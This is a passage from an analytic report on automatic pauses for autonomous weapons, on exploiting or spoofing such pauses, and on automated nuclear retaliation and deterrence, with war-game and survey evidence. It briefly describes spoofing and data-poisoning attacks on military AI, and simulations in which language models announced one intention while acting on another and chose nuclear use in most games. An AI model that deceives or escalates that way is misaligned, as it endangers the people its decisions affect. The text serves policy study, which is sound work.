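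The harm from a false trip depends on what the pause stops and for how long. Halting all fire for an hour could lose a battle, while halting only offensive fire for 30 seconds, with missile defences still running, might make little difference. A designer who keeps the pause short and narrow can therefore accept a more sensitive trigger.

The right setting also depends on the political situation. Suppose that in a severe crisis the 200 surges are half runaways and half attacks. The sensitive setting stops 25 more runaways than the cautious one but also pauses the force during 15 more attacks, so it is better only if a false trip does less than about 1.7 times the harm of a missed runaway. A commander would have good reason to turn the sensitivity down. Yet a crisis also brings more armed patrols into contact, and a runaway could then start a war that nobody wanted. The people choosing the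 setting would be those who most want to keep their weapons available, as they were when Strategic Air Command set its Minuteman locks to zero.

These percentages are made up, and no military has 200 real surges to estimate them from. Simulations and exercises could help, but they would reflect the designers' guesses about how an enemy's software behaves.

Using better evidence than the number of shots would reduce both kinds of mistake. A planned attack usually follows some preparation, such as jamming or the movement of ships, and tends to hit valuable targets in several places at once. A runaway starts wherever two patrols meet, and each side's shots follow closely on the other's. The pause can also provide evidence. If one side stops and the other stops seconds later, the two systems were probably reacting to each other. If the other side keeps shooting, the shooting is more likely to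 be part of a planned attack, but the force that paused comes under extra fire while finding this out.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* makes a related case for delay. It accepts that involving people may slow a weapon down, but argues that they can use the time to judge more accurately, especially whether a strike is proportionate or would endanger bystanders. The extra time helps only if they have new information to consider. On the Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed after the first report of trouble without an order to stop.

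### How an enemy could imitate a runaway

An enemy can try to change the percentages in the example. It might send a few cheap drones to exchange fire with a patrol in a pattern that looks like two machines reacting to each other, wait for the breaker to trip, and then launch its main attack at a force that has stopped shooting back. It could also feed false data to the sensors the breaker relies on. The Belfer Center calls this "spoofing" and lists it as a weakness of military AI, along with data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data used to train a model.

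If the imitation were perfect, an attack would be as likely as a runaway to trip the breaker under either setting. The sensitive setting would then leave the force paused in 19 of the 20 attacks instead of four, about a fivefold rise, and the cautious setting in 14 instead of one, a fourteenfold rise. Cautious design gives little protection against imitation. A pause would be worth having only if a false trip did less than nine times the harm of a missed runaway, because runaways are nine times as common as attacks.

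Imitating an accident perfectly would be hard, and the attack would have to start small, so the attacker would give up the chance to overwhelm the defence with a first blow. The attacker would also have to know roughly what trips the breaker. A government could keep the threshold secret or vary it at random, though a treaty partner would then find it harder to check that the breaker worked. Exempting defensive fire from the pause would help more, because the attacker would be safe from counterattack for a few minutes but would still have to get through the defences.

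A third party could abuse a breaker as well. Feaver and Geers note that a cyber attacker may disguise its work as another state's. Someone who wanted two rivals to fight could make an accidental clash look like a planned attack, so that neither side's breaker tripped.

### When the links fail

A breaker that monitors a whole force needs communications to collect reports of the fighting and to send the order to pause. Jamming can block both the reports and the order. A drone that has lost contact will not receive the order, so its designers must decide in advance whether it should halt, continue or only defend itself.

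| Default when links are lost | If an enemy is attacking | If there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The enemy can stop the force by jamming it | The force may lose some drones |
| Continue | The force keeps fighting | Weapons may go on attacking by mistake or after a ceasefire |
| Defend only | The force can protect itself but not strike back | Weapons may shoot at friends or bystanders who come close |

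Most drones currently halt when they lose contact with their operator because they cannot continue the mission alone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes the link to the operator as their critical weakness. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, most crash or drift off course. No country has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, though CSIS thinks Russia has come closest with its V2U.

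The case for letting weapons continue without contact rests on the prospect of a war with China. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If American drones halted whenever they lost contact, China could defeat them with jammers. But commanders cannot reach a force that continues after losing contact, and that may be when they most want to stop it. Such a force is a milder version of a fail-deadly system, because it carries out earlier orders and does not start a new war on its own.

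US policy has mostly chosen something between halting and continuing. Under the 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, it could not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 edition, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further instructions from its operator, which means it must break off if it has no working link.

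Such limits work like the turning points of Strategic Air Command's bombers, since the weapon can stop without receiving a message. A designer could also cap the number of shots. The limits would give each drone its own small breaker, which would work under jamming even if the force-wide one did not.

They would not prevent every flash war, however, because escalation can happen, as the flash crash did, while each program behaves as usual. A force-wide breaker would have to be part of the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. CSIS wants the directive to treat that software as a weapon system too. The 2023 text also excludes cyber capabilities, although Scharre expects flash wars to happen first in cyberspace.

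In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published that week, argued that defining autonomous weapons would achieve less than building human control into them.

For most forces, defending only is the best of the three defaults. A jammed drone could still shoot down something flying at it but could not cross a border to hit a base. The Pentagon's directive already treats defence more leniently, as it does not require special approval by senior officials for supervised systems that protect a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for its crew. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "supervised" means an operator can watch the weapon and halt it. No operator can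 do that once the link is lost. Defensive fire can also hit friendly forces even with people in charge, as when the Gettysburg shot down an American jet while defending itself and its carrier.

### Which fights are really too fast for people

If a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, the missile will arrive in 100 seconds. The crew must identify it, decide whether to fire, and fire early enough to try again if the first interceptor misses. When several missiles come at once, only a machine can do this fast enough.

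A slow attack drone at 50 metres per second would take ten minutes to cover the same distance. That is plenty of time to think about one drone, but if 200 arrive together, the defenders have three seconds for each. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to CSIS, or roughly 170 a day. Even slow weapons can therefore force a defender to automate if enough of them arrive together.

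Attacks with small drones are still less hurried than they look. CSIS reports that a typical strike in Ukraine takes three to six people to hit one target with one drone, including a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies want to automate these strikes because they take so many people and because jamming breaks the link to the drone. A drone doesn't have to choose its target within seconds to solve either problem.

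Cyber conflict includes both kinds of fight. Feaver and Geers accept that malicious code can do its damage before commanders have collected any evidence. In 2011, antivirus companies were already gathering more than 100,000 new samples a day, too many for people to review one by one. Some automatic defence is therefore unavoidable, but defence is also the easiest kind of automation to justify, because a network can block or discard hostile traffic without knowing who sent it, and a mistake usually harms nobody outside the network.

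Counterattacks are different. Feaver and Geers write that cyber operations usually move "at human speed", through many steps that defenders can spot and interrupt. A sophisticated attack can take months or years to prepare. Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet with attacks on Saudi Aramco, the Qatari company RasGas and several US banks. This argument is weaker than it was in 2017, because AI agents can now do much of the work that once took skilled hackers weeks. Still, a faster counterattack is not necessarily more useful. Attacking a foreign bank within seconds does no more to restore the victim's data than attacking it a week later, when investigators may know who was responsible.

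A planner can test whether speed is necessary by asking what would be lost if the military waited an hour. If the delay stops a ship's missile defence system from firing, the ship may be lost. Almost nothing is lost if the target is an enemy port or a fixed command post, or if the response is nuclear retaliation by a state whose submarines can fire later. A breaker can pause such attacks with little risk, even though software may be able to plan and launch them in seconds.

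Some attacks on an enemy are also defensive. Feaver and Geers would let US Cyber Command shut down a foreign computer if there were no other way to stop a grievous attack coming from it. The equivalent at sea is destroying a mobile launcher on the coast that has just fired at a ship and may fire again or drive away within minutes. This would protect the ship, but it would also mean bombing another country's territory, perhaps because of a sensor fault. A breaker that paused only offensive fire would spare the launcher while people checked whether the attack was real. If it was, the ship would also have to shoot down the next salvo, using up more of its limited supply of interceptors.

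## Automatic response as a source of credible threats

An automatic pause that gives people time to check whether an attack is real also gives their leaders time to decide against responding. Some strategists consider this a weakness, because an enemy who expects leaders to reconsider may risk an attack. They think a threat is more credible when nobody can call off the response, and an automatic pause reduces that credibility somewhat.

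The problem is hardest for a state that has promised to defend an ally with nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris", as Schwartz and Horowitz recall in *Out of the Loop* (2025). Moscow had reason to doubt that any American president would order a nuclear strike to save France, because the Soviet Union would probably have responded by striking American cities.

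### Schelling and Fearon on commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling looked for ways to make such threats believable. He used the game of chicken as an illustration, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent the crash. Giving up the choice helps him if the other driver sees him do it and has not just done the same.

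Schelling also imagined two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless he gets his way, the other has little reason to believe him, because both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where he might accidentally slip. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He saw nuclear crises as a "competition in risk taking", which the side willing to bear more danger tends to win.

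An automated weapon could make a threat credible in two ways. A reliable weapon removes its owner's choice about whether to respond, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, while an unreliable one increases the risk of disaster for both sides.

In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they are serious. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, for example with a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs by spending something in advance, for example by sending forces overseas. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies this distinction to autonomous weapons.

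Suppose a leader would lose 10 units by carrying out a threat and 4 by backing down, and so will back down. A public pledge that adds 8 to the loss from backing down raises it to 12, and the leader will now carry out the threat. Spending 8 on a deployment instead adds 8 to the loss from either choice, for a total of 18 if the leader carries out the threat and 12 if the leader backs down, so the leader still prefers to back down. The deployment can persuade a rival only indirectly, as evidence that the leader cares about the dispute, since a leader who cared little would probably not have paid for it.

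Stationing troops abroad can make a threat more credible, both because it costs money and because a president would find it hard to ignore an attack on them. Glenn Snyder, another deterrence theorist, compared troops on an ally's soil to a "plate-glass window" that an invader has to break. The United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin in 1961 for this purpose.

### What a machine adds to the threat

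Suppose state A wants a territory that state B has promised to defend with nuclear weapons, and each state could destroy the other. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A does not attack | 0 | 0 |
| A attacks and B holds back | +10 | −10 |
| A attacks and B launches | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If B's leader decides after the attack, the choice is between losing 10 and losing 1,000, and a sensible leader will not retaliate. A can work this out beforehand, so it attacks. If a machine automatically launches B's missiles in response to an attack, B's leader has nothing to decide. A must then choose between 0 and −1,000, so it does not attack.

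Launching would still be irrational for B after the attack. But B made its decision earlier, when it switched the machine on and could reasonably expect never to suffer the consequences of a launch. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the machine has this advantage because a computer does not factor in the harmful effects of a nuclear strike unless somebody has programmed it to.

Three conditions must hold for the machine to deter A. A must know about the machine before attacking, since a secret machine cannot influence its decision. A must believe that the machine is switched on and would work. A must also believe that B cannot override it, because otherwise B's leader would cancel the launch to avoid losing 1,000, and A would expect this. An override matters less if the launch comes too quickly for anyone to use it.

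A need not be certain of any of this. If it puts the chance that the machine will launch at m, an attack is worth 10 × (1 − m) − 1,000 × m, which is negative when m exceeds about 1%. But the same low threshold applies to threats that people would have to carry out, so a 1% chance that a frightened or furious leader would order the strike deters A just as well as a 1% chance that a machine would launch it. Automation therefore adds the most deterrence when a rival is almost sure that people would hold back, or wants the territory so badly that a small risk will not stop it.

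### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for automated retaliation is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two US deterrence specialists. They begin with the shrinking time a president would have to respond to an attack. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, and a stealthy one might reach US command centres before anyone detected it.

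Their system would have the president choose responses to various attacks in advance. Software would then detect an attack, select the matching response from the approved list, and direct the launch. This would go further than the Soviet Perimeter system, which passed authority to officers in a bunker. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), summed up the idea as giving AI control over the launch button.

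The proposal is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin also consider three alternatives:

- building forces that could better survive a first strike, such as missiles that move by road and rail
- attacking first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to strike
- stationing missiles close to rivals' territory, so that they would have just as little time and might agree to negotiate

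They concede that AI has failed many times, and that software cannot practise nuclear war over and over as it can practise the board game Go. They mainly wanted to show that US modernization plans took too little account of shrinking decision time, and were less concerned with which option the United States chose.

Lowther and McGiffin want a machine because people might be too slow to retaliate. Schelling's argument supports using one for a different reason, which is that people might sensibly decide not to retaliate. A secure second-strike force would solve the problem of speed without automation. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on such a force would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But an automatic launch would not stop the incoming missiles either, so it could save lives only by deterring the attack.

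### A blockade that fires by itself

Automated threats can also use conventional weapons. Sacks, a Marine Corps reserve captain writing in the National Defense University's journal, imagines a naval blockade by autonomous weapons. The defender has permanently set them to fire on any foreign vessel that comes within a certain distance, and a rival's crewed ships are approaching. Whether the ships turn back depends on how predictably the weapons work and how well the defender has communicated this.

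| | Rival has received the message | Rival has not received the message |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons work predictably | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| Weapons do not work predictably | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable situation, because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if a ship crosses it. A bluff works only until the rival begins to doubt it and has a reason to test the line. If the weapons are reliable but the rival does not know it, the defender has paid for weapons that may not deter the rival. In the last case, neither side knows what the weapons will do.

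Sacks therefore recommends testing autonomous weapons where rivals can watch. The tests would help meet two of the conditions for a credible automated threat, since the rival would know about the weapons and see them work. But they would not show that the defender could not switch the weapons off. Sacks assumes that the weapons stay in autonomous mode, but an approaching captain might suspect that an admiral could still radio them to hold fire.

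A predictable response can also be a mistake. Weapons that fire on every foreign vessel inside the line would fire on a warship that had lost its engines and drifted across. A navy often has good reason to fire on ships that break its blockade, so its threat may be believable without automation. The commitment argument applies more strongly to nuclear threats, where mistakes would do far more harm.

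### Accidents, secrecy and reluctant leaders

In the example of states A and B, B loses 10 if A takes the territory and 1,000 if its machine starts a nuclear war by mistake. The machine is worth switching on only if it prevents more than 100 attacks for every mistaken launch. A more severe threatened punishment strengthens the threat, but it also makes a mistaken launch more harmful.

Schwartz and Horowitz give several reasons to expect mistakes. Automated flight software contributed to fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. There is little data from nuclear wars to train a launch system on, and the data people supply may reflect their fears. A Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike from selective information that tended to confirm Soviet suspicions, and it contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

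Hackers could also interfere with automated launch systems. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack a rival's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. A rival with such access might disable an automated launch system before attacking, which would defeat the system's purpose. Others might use their access to start a war between their enemies.

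By Schelling's logic, some risk of accident could help the side making the threat by frightening the other side into giving way. This works only if giving way reduces the risk. If a machine might fire whatever the rival does, the rival has no reason to comply and perhaps a reason to destroy the machine first. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that Schelling's account of deterrence also requires reassurance, meaning that a rival who complies must expect to escape punishment. She thinks autonomy could make a threat more credible but weaken this reassurance, especially if nobody can reverse the machine's decision or the rival is unsure whether anyone can.

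Johnson, a specialist in nuclear weapons and AI, objects more broadly that replacing human empathy, intuition and critical thinking with software in strategic decisions will be fundamentally destabilizing. Proponents of the commitment argument accept much of this description but see the lack of human judgement as an advantage. Which side is right depends on whether, in a crisis, it is more often necessary for someone to change course or for a rival to believe that nobody will.

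Proving that the machine exists is difficult too. As Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a government will not publish the source code of its launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, governments also have an incentive to claim falsely that they have automated. A rival's spies may find out whether the system exists, and a leader who announces it in public stakes some reputation on the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think such claims are more believable from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army.

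Most leaders would be reluctant to hand over the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that politicians confident enough to reach the top will not give up the most important choice of their lives, and that autocrats are even less likely to. A US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though published requests would not necessarily reveal a secret programme.

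Leaders have given up control before, as Eisenhower did with his generals and Soviet leaders did with Perimeter, but mainly for emergencies in which they would be dead or out of reach and so have little control left to lose. A leader who automated a threat to win a crisis would give up the decision while alive and might later want to change it. A rival who knows how much leaders dislike giving up control this way has a further reason to suspect a bluff.

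### Three experiments with British voters and politicians

The most direct evidence on automated threats comes from three experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz ran in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions about this version, then read another in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against NATO countries if they ignore this warning.

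In one version of the nuclear threat, people kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, chosen at random. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were so few of them.

| Date and participants | Expected chance of nuclear use: automated compared with human-controlled threat | Willingness to cross the red line: automated compared with human-controlled threat |
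|---|---|---|
| September 2023, 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9% |
| February 2024, about 1,060 members of the public | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| October 2024, 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) | Support about 9 percentage points lower |

Automation had an effect in all three experiments, but the effect varied. The public found automated threats more believable. MPs did not, but they were more willing to give in to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. Either explanation is possible, but the experiment tested neither.

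Explicit nuclear threats also had a clear effect, whether or not they were automated. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had a downside for Russia, since they increased support for British military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

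In the first experiment, members of the public also put the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 percentage points higher with automation than without it. MPs' estimates did not differ significantly, at 28.2% and 26.3%. If MPs are typical of the people who would make the decision, fear of accidents may strengthen an automated threat less than Schelling's example of the climbers suggests.

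Some of the difference between the groups in the first experiment may reflect how far Russia had already gone. Participants who read about the automated threat learned that the launch system was already on, while the others learned only that Putin had given his order to the military. The description of the automated threat also stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence for the second experiment because a real system might have an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant. The theory predicts this if people suspect an override, but the two experiments used different samples and the difference between their results may be chance.

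Participants also had better information than a real government would. The scenario stated that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, so there was little need to prove that the machine existed. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and note that many participants did not change their views. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at nearly 40% even for a human-controlled threat. In the example of states A and B, 1% was enough to stop an attack. The MPs may have valued the promise to Estonia far more than A values its territory, or people may treat a nuclear strike in a questionnaire less seriously than a real one.

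### War games with human players

Players in a war game, unlike survey participants, have to respond to one another. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND game about a conventional conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. Players changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve, much as Schelling's driver throws away the wheel. The speed of the systems then led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

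The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Snyder's plate-glass window offers one explanation, since a government can ignore the loss of a drone more easily than the deaths of its soldiers. Automation might then restrict a leader's choices while reducing what the leader has at stake. RAND called the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often either effect would occur. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore, et al., 2020), a separate RAND study, compared how well remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles fought, but did not examine whether they deterred anyone.

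CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes later games, from early 2023, that used random assignment. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and decision-making, and the other did not. The organizers had fixed the rival's moves in advance so that it escalated in every round.

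The two groups chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and force at first, and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. They differed significantly in the last round, after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes. Players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities hit back harder, though without using nuclear weapons. Some argued that they had to escalate to end the fighting. Secrecy about automation could therefore provoke a harsher attack instead of caution, which supports Sacks's case for openness.

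The sample is too small to give much confidence in that result or in the similarities. If the 29 players were split about evenly, the groups would have had to differ by roughly 36 percentage points on a yes-or-no choice for the difference to be statistically significant. CSIS could easily have missed a smaller but still important effect. CSIS also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not whether the rival had made an automatic threat.

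### Language models as players, and the missing test of restraint

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) put models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers and let them announce one intention and act on another. The models produced about 760,000 words of strategic reasoning. AI Frontiers reports that they resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

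Such results describe how particular models behave in particular scenarios. A model does not lose a city or answer to voters, so its choices are poor evidence of how a government would respond to an automated threat. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly finds that abstract simulations offer limited insight into real escalation. After running their own game, League and Dawson argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the cause of the models' aggression is also unclear. Matlin (2026) adds in *Position* that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens next in the simulated world, so escalation in a game may reflect how the model decides outcomes as much as its strategy.

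The evidence from people supports a limited version of the commitment argument, in which an automated nuclear threat can be somewhat more persuasive than a human-controlled one if the target already has good reason to believe the automated system exists. Nobody has shown that a government could create that belief in a real crisis, or that the same advantage extends to drones and missile defences. The RAND game gives some reason to expect that weapons set to autonomous modes as a signal will sometimes escalate a conflict against their owners' wishes.

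There appears to be no comparable test of automated restraint. None of these experiments asked people whether they would be more willing to attack a force that paused automatically, and none of the games gave players such a force to command. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes a related proposal, "default-to-delay", under which nuclear command systems would slow down automatically when they received anomalous data, but it reports no trial. Schwartz and Horowitz's method could partly test the effect of a pause by having one group read about a force that always responded immediately and another read about the same force with a short automatic pause.

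## Whether an automatic pause weakens deterrence

Nobody has tested whether automatic pauses invite attacks, so the case against them rests on reasoning. It runs in five steps:

1. Deterrence needs a response that the attacker considers likely.
2. A pause makes a response less likely, or delays it.
3. The attacker knows about the pause.
4. The attacker can set off the pause, or gain ground without setting it off.
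5. Attacking therefore looks more worthwhile, and deterrence weakens.

The conclusion follows if the first four steps hold, but each of them holds for some forces and threats and not for others.

### How likely a response has to be

Let B be what an attacker gains if nobody responds, and C what it loses if somebody does. If the attacker puts the chance of a response at q, the attack is worth (1 − q) × B − q × C on average. This is negative, and the threat deters, when

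q > B / (B + C).

The table applies the formula to two attacks, using invented numbers. Without a pause, the attacker expects a response 90% of the time. A pause that cancels 30% of responses lowers this to 63%, and one that cancels 40% lowers it to 54%.

| Attack | B | C | Chance of response needed to deter | Value of attacking at 90% | At 63% | At 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid that would bring heavy retaliation | 20 | 80 | 20% | −70 | −43 | −34 |
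| Seizure of valuable territory | 60 | 40 | 60% | −30 | −3 | +6 |

The raid remains a very bad choice for the attacker under either pause. The seizure is still deterred under the milder pause, but only barely, and it is not deterred under the other. Even at 63%, a government should worry, because an attacker who slightly overestimates its chances would go ahead.

Deterrence therefore needs a likely response only when the prize is large compared with the punishment. With nuclear threats, the punishment is usually far larger than the prize, and in the earlier example of states A and B, about a 1% chance of a response was enough to deter.

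A likely response does not always restrain a rival, either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between language models. When Anthropic's model Claude played against itself, each side had good reason to believe the other's threats, but the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7, among the fastest endings in the tournament. One pairing of models is weak evidence about governments, but the result fits an older criticism of deterrence theory by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, that credibility can embolden a state as well as restrain its rival. The formula cannot represent this effect because it sets a state's loss from holding back at zero.

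### Punishment can wait, but denial often cannot

A strike on the attacker's home port does about as much damage ten minutes later, so a short pause hardly weakens a threat of punishment. The objection is that delay gives leaders time to lose their nerve. A CSIS brief on presidential launch authority records a similar concern that requiring other officials to agree to a nuclear strike could slow the response to an imminent attack and make US promises less credible.

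*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, explains why even punishment cannot wait indefinitely. If Russia used a nuclear weapon in a war over the Baltic states and NATO took too long to respond, Russia might strike again, move more troops into the territory it had seized, or wait for the alliance to split. These pressures would build over hours or days, according to the study, so a pause of a few minutes would matter little unless it turned into a longer delay. That could happen if resuming fire required a new political decision that nobody wanted to make.

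Denial is more sensitive to time. In another invented example, 40 landing craft head for an island, and the defender's armed drones have 20 minutes to attack them. The drones sink three craft every two minutes, or 30 in all. Ten craft land, but the attacker needs 15 to hold the island, so the landing fails. If a breaker stops the drones for the first four minutes, they sink only 24 craft, and the 16 that land are enough to take and hold the island.

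The defender could still fight to recover the island, but by then the attacker would have dug in. The delay may therefore lower C, the attacker's expected loss, without changing the chance of a response. If fortifying the island cuts C from 40 to 20, deterrence requires a 75% chance of a response instead of 60%.

An automatic pause that made drones safer could also make nuclear weapons more dangerous if it weakened conventional defences. Horowitz warns that states which fear losing a conventional war at machine speed may turn to launch on warning or pre-delegation. He is writing about fast warfare in general, but a state could have the same fear if its own automatic pause might make it lose a battle.

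### Winnefeld's delayed nuclear response

Delay does not always make a response less likely. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, commanded NORAD, which watches for attacks on North America, and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), he proposed that a president who receives warning of a nuclear attack should be able to order a response that begins a few hours later. He calls this option "decide under attack".

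The response would use submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off immediately, and any land-based missiles that survived. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order before the response began. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order. A president who was certain of the attack could still launch at once.

Winnefeld had watched many exercises and thought a president would very probably be unsure in the few minutes available. If the only choices are to launch immediately or do nothing, an unsure president may start a war over a false alarm or fail to answer a real attack. In an example with invented numbers, the president has a 50% chance of being sure enough to launch at once. If the president is unsure and doesn't launch, there is a 60% chance that someone orders retaliation later. The total chance of a response is 80%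 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). If an unsure president instead always orders a delayed response, and it works 95% of the time, the total rises to 97.5%.

Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, add that the option of a delayed order would make cyber attacks on warning systems less useful. An enemy might combine a real strike with false data, hoping that the president would be too confused to respond. With a delayed order, confusion need not stop the response. Unlike Winnefeld, they would also have the United States abandon launch under attack, because they think that merely being able to do it pushes a president to hurry. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of land-based missiles survived a first strike.

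Three months before Winnefeld's article appeared, Chambers and colleagues argued against giving up prompt launch because they thought, as Harold Brown had in the 1970s, that the option made a first strike look riskier to an attacker. Their objection applies to Falcone and colleagues' version but barely applies to Winnefeld's. An article in War on the Rocks criticizes a US Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, for making a similar case for readiness without weighing the danger of a surprise attack against the danger that training for prompt launch would lead to a mistaken launch.

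A more serious problem for Winnefeld is that the cancellation might not get through. He considers this extremely unlikely, since it would take a false warning, an order to respond, and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the incapacity of a president with no successor at hand. But that estimate depends on these events being unrelated. Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy who could fake an attack on several warning systems might also cut communications after the president had given the order. They reply that some links would probably still work, because no real warheads would have landed. The cancellation would have to reach every submarine and bomber that had received the order over those links, or a false alarm could still end in a nuclear strike.

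The president must also live long enough to give the order. In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) examine weapons that enter a partial orbit and then drop onto a target. They find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that would destroy most US nuclear forces, but about ten warheads might be enough to hit the main command targets, which are few. If Russia or China disguised such an attack as a satellite launch, Washington might have seven to nine minutes between the first sign of trouble and the explosions. If the attacker used two rockets launched hours apart, it might have less than four. They expect a government to consider such a risky attack only if it already thought nuclear war was likely.

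With so little warning, the president might be unable to order any response, immediate or delayed. Moving the president or a successor to an aircraft during a crisis would help. Arranging responses in advance would also help, although that could bring back the risks of pre-delegation.

Under Winnefeld's proposal, the response goes ahead unless someone cancels it, so the force is fail-deadly for those few hours and the threat is more credible. A breaker that automatically resumed fire after a fixed time would work the same way, and an attacker could not defeat it by jamming the order to resume. But a mistaken exchange would also resume unless someone stopped it in time. A breaker that waited for a human order to resume would be safer against mistakes but easier to exploit.

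### Aggressors who exploit a pause

An attacker who knows about a breaker might trip it by imitating an accident. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for confidence that the weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Testing a breaker to that standard would mean having skilled opponents try to trip it.

Staying below the threshold gives an attacker only a limited advantage, because the defender's weapons keep working normally unless the breaker trips. But if the escalation metric counts both sides' forces, the defender may trip the breaker by sending reinforcements, while the attacker still holds what it has already taken.

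In an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown, Gould and Hamilton give three replies to the worry that pauses favour aggressors. They would design the metric to detect subtler forms of aggression, let defenders respond proportionally, and accept some short-term tactical defeats to prevent a wider war.

A metric that detects subtler aggression helps if the breaker stops both sides, but if the aggressor has disconnected its own breaker, a more sensitive metric only stops the defender sooner. It would be better to treat a slow seizure of territory as evidence that the conflict is not accidental, and so as a reason for the defender's breaker not to trip.

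Letting defenders respond proportionally is sensible, but "proportional" needs a definition that software can apply. Suppose each side's system tries to match the last strike but overestimates its size by 10%. Each response is then 1.1 times the size of the last strike, and the tenth is about 2.6 times the size of the original. If the rule limits each response to 80% of the last strike's estimated size, the same error makes each response at most 0.88 times the size of the last strike, and the tenth at most about 28% of the original. A limit somewhat below the estimated size of the last strike would let a defender hit back while the exchange died down.

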